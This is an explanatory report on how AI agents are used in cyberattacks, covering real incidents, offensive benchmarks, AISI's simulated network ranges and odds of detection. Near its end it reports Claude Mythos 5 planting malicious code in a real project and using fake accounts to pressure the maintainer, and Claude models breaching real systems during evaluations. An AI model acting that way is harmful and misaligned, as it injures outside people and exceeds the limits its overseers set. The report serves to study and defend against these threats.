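| Credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | One organisation's cloud, then third parties | Nearly all of the theft, after the first break-in | Unclear | Thousands of credentials taken in under six hours | Mandiant traced it, according to SiliconANGLE |
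| ARTEX and similar frameworks, autumn 2026 | Organisations in several sectors, reportedly including the European Commission | Highly automated | Mostly commodity weaknesses, plus weaknesses in APIs | Some downtime; footholds for later activity | Organisations reported incidents, according to Martin |
| Swiss cases, November 2026 | Five organisations, three of them critical infrastructure operators | Agents assisted; exact share unclear | Probably poor passwords or known flaws | Four successful attacks; no major outages | Reports to the Swiss NCSC |
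| Italian campaigns, described November 2026 | A large number of systems | Agents ran without human input | Vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and stolen credentials combined | Break-ins within a few hours | CSIRT Italia observed them, according to The Hacker News |
| Perplexity, October–November 2026 | Perplexity | Almost all | The agent looked for exposed credentials and weaknesses in web services | No access | Perplexity's own monitoring, according to The Hacker News |

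The firewall campaign is the only detailed case in which the attack route is firmly established. The NCSC's finding covers more incidents but gives no figures, so nobody can calculate from this record what percentage of agents' attacks used commodity weaknesses.

### What attackers ask AI for

For its 2026 breach report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 malicious actors who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the security blog jcmunera.pages.dev (2026). The median actor sought help with about 15 catalogued attack techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", CGTN (2026) reports. Verizon added that this assessment might already be out of date.

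News accounts differ on what the study's 2.5% figure measures. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of all AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. theCUBE Research applies the figure to malware development, reporting that fewer than 2.5% of observations involved less common techniques with few earlier malware examples. On the narrower reading, the figure is of little use for judging how attackers get in, because an attacker can deliver ordinary malware through a zero-day.

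theCUBE Research reported that phishing, which needs no software flaw, made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access. But this figure counts requests for AI help, which may never lead to a break-in.

Guru and colleagues extended the study to 832 accounts and found that 560 (67%) had used AI to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a network. Most of the attackers were therefore using AI to prepare, and relatively few were using it inside a victim's systems, so the study is a weak guide to what the frameworks of autumn 2026 exploit.

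Attackers' use of AI changed during the study. The share of actors with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They selected the 832 accounts because enough was known about them to classify their techniques, so the sample leaves out banned accounts whose activity was less clear.

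### Do the known cases favour old weaknesses?

Investigators can report only the attacks they notice, and careless attackers are easier to notice. Amazon could describe the firewall campaign in detail because the attacker had left plans and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. An exposed server also led investigators to the two other companies targeted alongside Perplexity. The NCSC finds the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect but warns that future ones may be stealthier. An attacker who hopes to use an unknown flaw for months has good reason to be quieter.

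Some AI use goes unseen even when the attacker makes mistakes. Anthropic can study only people who use its models. The Hacker News' September article describes UNC6508, a China-linked group that Google suspects of running an open model on compromised cloud systems. Providers of commercial models couldn't monitor it there. And if a victim discovers a slow, careful intrusion, investigators may see no sign of AI and record the attack as a human one.

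Reporting also distorts the picture, because the small and medium-sized Swiss companies came forward voluntarily and companies have little reason to report a failed attack. Four successes in five therefore can't be taken as the success rate of AI agents. In the espionage campaign, where Anthropic could see activity on its own service, the attackers succeeded against only a handful of roughly 30 targets. Perplexity did publicise a failed attack, but it could present the failure as a success for its own security. The two companies that reportedly lost credentials remain unnamed.

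The agreement between the three agencies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they may not have worked independently. They issued their warnings within days of each other, the same frameworks appear in more than one warning, and the Swiss agency shares information with foreign partners. If investigators in several countries are looking for traces of ARTEX, they will find the kinds of attack that ARTEX users carry out, and all three agencies could miss an attacker who uses a private framework.

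The record could also be missing many thefts through commodity weaknesses. Thefts from open servers can go unnoticed, as in Verizon's data. Zero-days also attract attention that leaked passwords don't, because software makers and security companies investigate them and warn every customer.

#### How large would the bias have to be?

Let *r* be how many times likelier an attack through a commodity weakness is to become public than one through a novel attack path. Then

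published odds = true odds × *r*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 of every 100 published attacks used commodity weaknesses, which is odds of 19 to 1. If these attacks are 4 times as likely to be published as other attacks (*r* = 4), the odds among all attacks are 4.75 to 1, and commodity weaknesses account for about 83% of them. Their share would fall to half only if *r* reached 19.

Nobody has measured *r*, but it probably varies with the attacker's aim. A criminal who uses a zero-day against thousands of companies gives thousands of security teams a chance to notice, so a ratio of 19 seems too high for mass attacks. It is more plausible for espionage, where an intruder may choose five targets and try to stay hidden in all of them. The claim that agents mostly use old weaknesses is therefore more likely to be true of mass attacks by criminals than of espionage.

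#### Evidence that depends less on being noticed

Amazon still found the firewall attacker only because of the exposed server, but the attacker's notes record failures as well as successes, so Amazon could compare what the attacker tried with what worked within the campaign. Weak logins worked better for the attacker than known software flaws. The comparison doesn't show how well a zero-day would have worked, because the attacker lacked the skill to build even a custom exploit for a known flaw.

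Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during the companies' own security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases through basic means such as exposed credentials. In July, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Because Martin's finding covers most cases but not all, it doesn't establish which kind of weakness Hugging Face had.

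Later discoveries may change this picture more than any of these checks. The BRICKSTORM intrusions reported by Mandiant lasted 393 days on average, whereas Perplexity flagged its attacker within about two weeks. If an agent used an unknown flaw to enter a network in September 2026 and stayed hidden for 393 days, the victim would not discover it until autumn 2027.

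## What do benchmarks say about known and unknown flaws?

Investigators see only the attacks that someone noticed. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models, avoid that problem because researchers record every success and failure. In 2024, agents could exploit many software flaws when given a published description, but rarely without one. In tests by September 2026, the best agents could also find many flaws, but they failed more often at using a flaw to take control of the software than at finding one. Benchmarks are a poor guide to attacks that use open servers or leaked passwords, because almost all of their tasks involve software flaws.

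### How a test works

The researchers put vulnerable software in an isolated environment and give the agent tools and a goal. They also choose how much to reveal. The agent may get a description of the flaw, the software's source code, the patch, or only the address of a running website.

A program usually checks the result. In some tests, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, that it can read only after breaking in. In others, it has to write an input that makes the software crash. The program then runs that input on the software as it was before and after the patch. If only the older version crashes, the agent has triggered the right flaw.

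An agent's benchmark score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The higher number tends to appear in headlines.

### 87% with a description, 7% without

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) tested agents on 15 published flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. A "one-day" is a public flaw that some users have not yet patched. Given descriptions of the flaws, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts each, and succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%).

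All 15 flaws were known, so this gap does not measure the difference between known flaws and real zero-days. Withholding the description only simulates a zero-day, by testing whether the agent could have found and exploited the flaw if nobody had published it.

The gap between GPT-4's results with and without descriptions reflects more than the difficulty of finding flaws. Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. At its success rate with descriptions, it would have exploited about four. Either the description also helped with the exploit, or the search used up effort that the agent needed later. The agent took slightly fewer steps without a description (21.3 on average, against 24.3), although it had more to do. Fang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the model could handle only a limited amount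 of text at once.

That limit was temporary. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a follow-up study from the same group found that teams of agents sharing information could exploit flaws without being given a description of them.

### Three larger benchmarks

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws in open-source web applications, all rated critical and published over six weeks in 2024. The agent attacks a running copy of the application, with or without a description of the flaw. It succeeds if it causes any of eight kinds of damage, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. The paper reports top scores of 25% with a description and 13% without, for agents running on GPT-4o with five attempts. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists lower figures for the original test, between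 7% and 12.5%, with little difference between the two settings.

One agent in CVE-Bench did better when it wasn't given a description of the flaw. It then sometimes found another flaw that was easier to exploit than the one described. A real attacker can also use any flaw that works, so a test that accepts only one can underrate an agent.

*CyberEvolver* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on the first version of CVE-Bench by February 2026. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because auditors had found problems with how that version judged success, which its developers later corrected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, retired CVE-Bench as saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum for the test to separate strong models.

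*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source software to find crashes. All are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. In the main task, the agent receives the source code and a short description of the flaw and must trigger it. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

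CyberGym is now close to saturated as well. The best agent in the original study scored 22%. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, had scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

Wang and colleagues also varied how much they told the agent about each flaw. GPT-4.1 triggered about 9% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without one. The ratio between these rates is much smaller than in the 2024 study. The 3.5% may understate what the agent could do, because the checker looked for one particular flaw in a large program that might contain others.

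*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates finding flaws from exploiting them most clearly. It uses 40 flaws in 25 real systems for which companies had paid outside researchers rewards, called bug bounties, of up to $30,485. An agent has up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding and exploiting a flaw with no hints, exploiting a flaw from a full report, and patching it. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of the flaws when given a report, but found and exploited only 5% without one. An OpenAI agent had the best score for finding flaws, at 12.5%. The models date from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

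When Zhang and colleagues told the agents only what general category of flaw to look for, the total value of the flaws the eight agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Fewer than 1,000 such categories exist, so an attacker with enough computing power could have an agent try them one by one. Anyone who can pay for more attempts may therefore be able to gain part of the advantage that a description of the flaw provides.

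### From triggering a flaw to taking control

CyberGym counts a crash as a success, but a crash is often only the first step of an attack. To take over a computer, the attacker usually has to make the flawed program run the attacker's own code, and modern software has defences meant to prevent that. Newer benchmarks test whether AI agents can complete this harder step.

*ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the core of the Linux operating system, and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. OpenAI used a version with 869. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has to run code on the target and retrieve a flag, and a second AI model checks that it used the intended flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% in September 2026, compared with 30.4% for Claude Fable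 5.1 and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Astra did better on SEC-Bench Pro, which OpenAI uses to test how well agents discover flaws in the JavaScript engines of two browsers. It scored 85.4%, finding and triggering most of the flaws, whereas in the other test it failed to gain control through more than half of them, even with the trigger supplied. The two tests cover different software, so comparing the scores can't show the exact gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. But Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its own models. In July 2026, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but remained "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

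In 2024, agents needed someone to point out the flaw, but in these newer tests, building the exploit is the bigger obstacle. This matters especially for unknown flaws, because an attacker who finds one has to build the exploit from scratch, while someone has often already published an exploit for a known flaw.

The choice of benchmark can hide progress in developing exploits. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat the general GPT-5.5 by less than four points on CyberGym (85.6% against 81.8%), but by more than 13 points on ExploitGym (39.5% against 25.95%). The research group Epoch AI describes similar confusion earlier in 2026 over Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The released version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two were nearly saturated.

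*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests the full sequence of discovering a flaw, proving that it exists and patching it, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. The September scores are not upper limits. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

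### Which groups of weakness do they cover?

Benchmarks don't fit neatly into the categories of commodity weaknesses, newly patched flaws and zero-days, because a test doesn't specify when the attack happens relative to the patch. A test that describes an old flaw to the agent could represent an attack on a company that is a day late with the patch or one that is five years late, because the agent's task is the same in both cases.

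| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent gets | Top score and date | Nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical web flaws | A running application, with or without a description | 90%, February 2026 (saturated) | Known flaws with a description; simulated zero-days without one |
| CyberGym | 1,507 memory-safety flaws | Source code and a description | 85.6%, June 2026 (nearly saturated) | Known flaws |
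| BountyBench | 40 flaws that earned rewards | Source code and a running system, with or without a report | 67.5% with a report, 12.5% without, May 2025 | Known flaws with a report; simulated zero-days without one |
| ExploitGym | 869 flaws in OpenAI's version | Source code, a description and a trigger | 42.4%, September 2026 | Known flaws |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | Source code, a description and the patch | 100%, September 2026 (saturated) | Newly patched or long-unpatched flaws |
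| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 flaws in browser engines | A task to discover flaws | 85.4%, September 2026 | Simulated zero-days |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets | Source code | 45.5%, September 2026 | Zero-days, with one exception |

Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, comes closest to directly measuring skill with zero-days. All but one of the flaws it uses were still unknown to the software's makers, so they couldn't have been described in the agent's training data. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one. Outside such tests, agents have also found unknown flaws in widely used software.

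None of the benchmarks in the table scores agents on finding an open server or a leaked password. In CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues forbade agents to guess passwords by brute force, one of the most common attacks, and gave the main accounts random passwords to discourage it. That makes sense in a test of software flaws, but it excludes a weakness that intruders used to get into hundreds of real firewalls.

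BountyBench classifies one of its 40 flaws as a "security misconfiguration". By the definitions used here it is a software flaw, because the program mishandles certain documents and the fix is to change the code. Another entry, an unsafe default setting, is closer to a misconfiguration, but BountyBench puts it in a different category.

Benchmark designers have good reasons to leave such weaknesses out. An open server takes so little skill to enter that most models would probably score close to 100%, making the test useless for comparing them. The hard part for an attacker is finding the few open servers among millions of closed ones, and a benchmark that starts the agent at a single vulnerable target skips that step. Simulated networks, a separate kind of test, can include passwords for the agent to find.

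The omission still skews the debate. An AI company can report that its new model went from 30% to 42% on software exploits, and journalists and policymakers can track that score across releases. If the same model also became ten times faster at finding exposed passwords, no score would change. People who judge the threat by these scores will therefore see rapid progress with software flaws and may conclude that the danger is growing there.

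Some of the best evidence on ordinary weaknesses has come from tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Most of the AI companies' incidents of this kind in the summer of 2026 involved basic methods such as using exposed credentials, which a benchmark score would not have predicted.

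### Does a high score mean more harm?

A benchmark score is a success rate under conditions researchers chose. Several of those conditions make attacks look easier than they are, though their effect differs between known and unknown flaws.

#### Memorised answers

A model's training data can include public write-ups of the flaws used to test it, a problem called contamination. Wang and colleagues compared results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended and found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models tested. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 9 of the 11 flaws that were too recent for its training data, nearly the same as its overall rate.

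Contamination looks more serious in ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to break in. OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 11.5%. The recent flaws may be harder, and OpenAI may have scored the two versions differently, so memorisation may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100%.

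If the 100% came partly from memory, it is weak evidence about flaws that nobody has discovered. But an agent that remembers old exploits is still useful to an attacker facing a server that has gone unpatched for two years. Contamination therefore weakens the evidence that agents can carry out novel attacks much more than the evidence that they can exploit commodity weaknesses.

#### Targets that researchers can rebuild

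Researchers need software they can legally copy and run, so benchmarks favour open-source programs. Fang and colleagues left out closed-source products and any flaw they couldn't reproduce. Yet some of the most damaging attacks of 2025 exploited two closed-source products, Oracle's E-Business Suite and Microsoft's SharePoint.

A lack of source code is becoming less of a barrier to agents. SRE-Bench tests whether agents can figure out how a program works without its source code, using 19 programs written privately so that no model could have seen them. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

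A bigger difference is that benchmarks built from past flaws always contain something to find, while a real attacker may spend days on a program that has no flaw within the agent's reach. If an agent succeeds in half of such tests but only one real target in 20 contains a flaw of the kind tested, its success rate against real targets would be 2.5%. A low success rate matters less to attackers looking for misconfigurations, since checking whether a server has a login takes seconds.

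Some targets also remain too hard for these models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

#### Nobody watching

In most of these benchmarks, nobody notices a failed attempt or blocks the agent. To see how much that matters, let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed attempt alerts a defender, who then shuts the agent out. The chance of getting in within five attempts is

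*p* × (1 − *r*⁵) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 50%. An easy attack that works on 40% of attempts would succeed within five attempts in 57% of cases, down from 92% with nobody watching. For a hard attack that works on 5% of attempts, the chance of success would fall from 23% to 9%. Vigilant defenders therefore reduce the success of hard attacks proportionally more, because hard attacks need more attempts.

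An attacker can download a browser or an open-source program, let an agent fail on it a thousand times in private, and use only the finished exploit on a victim. Benchmarks without defenders are therefore fairly realistic when they test exploit development for public software. They are much less realistic for attacks on a company's own website or login page, where the agent has to experiment on the live system.

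Agents' ability to stay hidden lags behind their other skills. In a separate set of Irregular's tests, Astra averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation but 52% on evasion.

#### The price of failure

Fang and colleagues spent an average of $3.52 per attempt. At a 40% success rate, that comes to $8.80 per success, including the cost of failed attempts. They estimated that a human expert would cost $25.

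By the same figures, a description made each flaw much cheaper to exploit. Five attempts at each of 15 flaws, 75 in all, cost $264. With descriptions, that paid for exploits of 13 flaws, at about $20 each, compared with one flaw for the full $264 without them, assuming an attempt cost about the same. An attacker in 2024 who cared about cost would therefore have stuck to published flaws.

The savings from using old flaws shrink as agents improve, because fewer attempts fail. Irregular estimates that each success cost Astra about a third of what it cost Sol. Even $264 is trivial compared with the value of a working zero-day in popular software, so cost alone won't deter well-funded attackers from using new flaws. Cost matters more to criminals who attack many small companies for a modest return on each.

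#### Safeguards on or off

Commercial models normally refuse some requests that look like hacking, and extra software may block others. Anthropic says that switching off these safeguards is standard for security evaluations. According to noze, Astra's highest scores came from a version that customers can't use. These scores measure what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard.

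Leaving the safeguards on creates the opposite problem. In BountyBench, OpenAI's coding agents refused on safety grounds between 11% and 14% of the time, so their scores reflect unwillingness as well as inability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers sent Fable 5 a prompt that its safeguards flagged, they got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Unless they checked the logs, some testers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

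Which score is more realistic depends on the attacker. A criminal with an ordinary account has to get past the safeguards. A group running an open model on hijacked servers faces no provider's controls but is limited to what that model can do. The distinction may matter less for commodity weaknesses, because malicious requests can look the same as legitimate ones. For example, a provider can't easily stop a thief from asking a model to find a company's servers that don't require a login without also blocking the company's own security team.

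## How do AI agents fare against whole networks?

AI agents can now take over entire simulated company networks, including a well-protected one whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On a weakly protected network, agents succeed by finding and combining weaknesses that the designers planted. On the well-protected network, the best agents also devised their own techniques. Neither network had a security team, so the results only cover attacks that nobody interrupts.

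### Why a network is harder than a single flaw

In most single-flaw benchmarks, the researchers choose the target. On a network, the agent has to find the machines, decide which are worth attacking, and use what it gains on one to reach the next. Suppose an agent inside the retailer's network finds 40 machines, three old passwords and a printer with outdated software. Most of these don't help it get any further. One password opens a backup server that holds a copy of the customer database, but the agent can learn this only by trying the password there, and it may come across the server hours after it found the password.

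The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level single tasks but took over a whole simulated network in only three of ten attempts.

The way failures compound over many steps explains part of the gap. If an attack needs *n* steps and the agent completes each one with probability *s*, without retries, it completes the whole attack with probability *s*ⁿ. For an attack of 32 steps, an agent that completes 90% of steps succeeds about 3% of the time, while one that completes 98% succeeds about 52% of the time. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore greatly raise the success rate for the whole attack. Real agents can retry a failed step or look for another route, so their overall success depends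 less steeply on *s*.

### A network with weaknesses built in

The network that Mythos Preview attacked is a cyber range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's experts planted the weaknesses and arranged them into a route. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

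The range has no human defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore concludes only that a model solving the range can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
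| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | no figure |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open model) | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The middle rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the last three from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI produced with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with close scores, such as six and seven out of ten, but enough to show rapid progress. The best average rose from 22 steps to 28.5 between April and July 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC reported in March that the best public models had taken eighteen months to go from almost no progress on a realistic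 simulated attack to completing more than half of it.

AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expects it would have gotten further with a higher one. An attacker can therefore get somewhat better results just by letting an agent run for longer.

An agent that succeeded on one range did not always succeed on another. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The later version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

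### A network with no planted route

A planted route makes a test easier, however many steps it has, because the agent can be sure that a way through exists. AISI removed that assurance in Zero Energy, its hardest range, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design.

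*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections. The company's corporate, management and research systems have separate systems of accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines automatically looks for signs of attack. The agent began with a connection to the network but no login. It had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no hints about how.

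AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The figures for the two successful models were:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

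GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it might not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 74% would still have about a 3% chance of that result. Even so, the change from no successes to success in every attempt is too large to put down to luck. KBY Technologies notes that the three models came out between July and November 2026. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

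#### Was it really a hardened network?

AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether an agent can break in from outside than about what it can do once inside.

The error is also evidence that misconfigurations are hard to avoid. Specialists spent five months on a small network that they meant to be secure but still left a misconfiguration in it. Most companies have much larger networks and far less time to check them.

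Other differences from a real company made the attack easier. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because the group worked badly on simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. On the other hand, the attack may have been harder because Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in a real company. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, and it's hard to say whether this made the attack easier or harder.

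AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. That is a fair description of the models' abilities on this range, but a real attacker might do worse on a real network, where someone may be watching and the models' safeguards would normally be on.

### What changed, according to the NCSC

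The NCSC responded on 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its results, with Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the step change is that the most capable models could both find a complex attack path and carry it out. On The Last Ones, AISI's designers had done part of that work by making sure a path existed.

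AISI also reports that the models worked in a way it had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This resembles the work of a security researcher more than that of someone running through a list of known weaknesses.

The NCSC's post was prompted by results against a well-protected network, but it warns against reading them as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency does think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some proportion of UK organisations' networks, particularly those that fall short of its two standards for basic security, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework.

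#### Two NCSC posts in eight days

One week earlier, the same agency had written that attackers' agents were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. The two posts are consistent because they describe different models. Martin reports that the attackers in the November post mostly relied on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. AISI tested the strongest available models with their cyber safeguards turned off.

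That difference may not last long. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, since AISI's work suggests they trail the best models by four to six months. In 2025, AISI estimated the lag at six to ten months. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed about as many steps of The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in AISI's April results. This partial check is consistent with a short delay. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the range. But it remained well behind the best US models of the time, and its one success in ten attempts on a weakly defended network is far below the eleven in eleven on Zero Energy.

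### Would anyone have noticed?

Zero Energy's automated protection software didn't stop the models, but the range had no human or AI team to investigate alerts and shut an intruder out. AISI's results therefore can't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access in a live network.

Detection matters more in a long attack. The formula for completing every step also gives the chance of staying unnoticed at every step. With a hypothetical 5% chance per step of raising an alarm that someone acts on, an agent would get through 32 steps unnoticed only about 19% of the time. At 1% per step, it would do so about 72% of the time. Stealth could therefore matter as much to an attacker as skill with exploits.

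The evidence so far suggests that defenders can often detect agents' attacks. The NCSC said in March that attacks by the models then available tended to be fairly easy to detect, and in December it still thought attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on several simulated networks and found that they left warning signs when they faced defences. They also missed hidden parts of the networks, struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in, and performed very differently from one run to the next.

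The study dates from June, and the two Astra models' unbroken run of successes suggests that inconsistency is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models, at least on one range. The finding about warning signs may be more likely to still hold, though the tests themselves could account for some of the alarms. An agent has no reason to avoid setting off alarms if it loses nothing by doing so, and a criminal could instruct it to avoid them.

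Detection also helps only if someone responds in time. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. A company that reads its alerts only on weekdays would not learn of the attack until Monday, after it was over.

### Agents on real networks

Simulations leave out much of the mess of real organisations. In December 2025, Stanford researchers and colleagues published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which reported tests on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The study compared ten professional testers with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, the researchers' own framework for directing several agents at once.

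ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities and raised about two false alarms, so 82% of its reports were valid. The false alarms arose partly because it could mistake a harmless response from a website for a successful login. Overall, the agents raised more false alarms than the professionals did. Most of the existing agents did worse than ARTEMIS, which suggests that the software around the model made a large difference.

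ARTEMIS had the advantage of being able to examine many machines at once, while a person who noticed something promising had to leave it for later or drop something else. It also found a weakness in an old server that the professionals missed because their web browsers refused to open the server's outdated login page. ARTEMIS didn't need a browser. Its main disadvantage was with graphical interfaces, which are designed for a person with a mouse. Most of the professionals found a serious weakness that they could reach through such an interface. ARTEMIS examined the same system but reported only minor problems.

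Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. False alarms reduce that saving for a company testing its own security, because somebody has to check each report. They matter much less to an attacker, because if an agent mistakes a failed login for a successful one, the next step will usually reveal the error.

Several conditions limit the comparison. Participants worked for up to ten hours, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS also ran on models from 2025, which were much weaker than those of 2026. The result suggests that agents could already compete with professionals at searching a large, untidy network.

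Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of AISI's own research platform, a near copy used for testing changes before they go live. They found and fixed several real problems.

Although AISI employs security specialists, this search for commodity weaknesses still found things to fix. Agents make such weaknesses easier for anyone to find, so an intruder could use the same search against an organisation that hasn't already run it.

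Agents may also find a third route, through people. In a July 2026 test that AISI ran with internet access on and the provider's safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

### New flaws, or persistence with old ones?

Models got further on The Last Ones as they used more tokens, so persistence clearly helped. But it can't explain the differences between models, because they all had the same limit of 100 million tokens. Within that limit, GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and the most capable US models completed 28.5. Since AISI had planted the weaknesses along the route, the better models were mainly more skilled at finding and connecting weaknesses that somebody already knew about.

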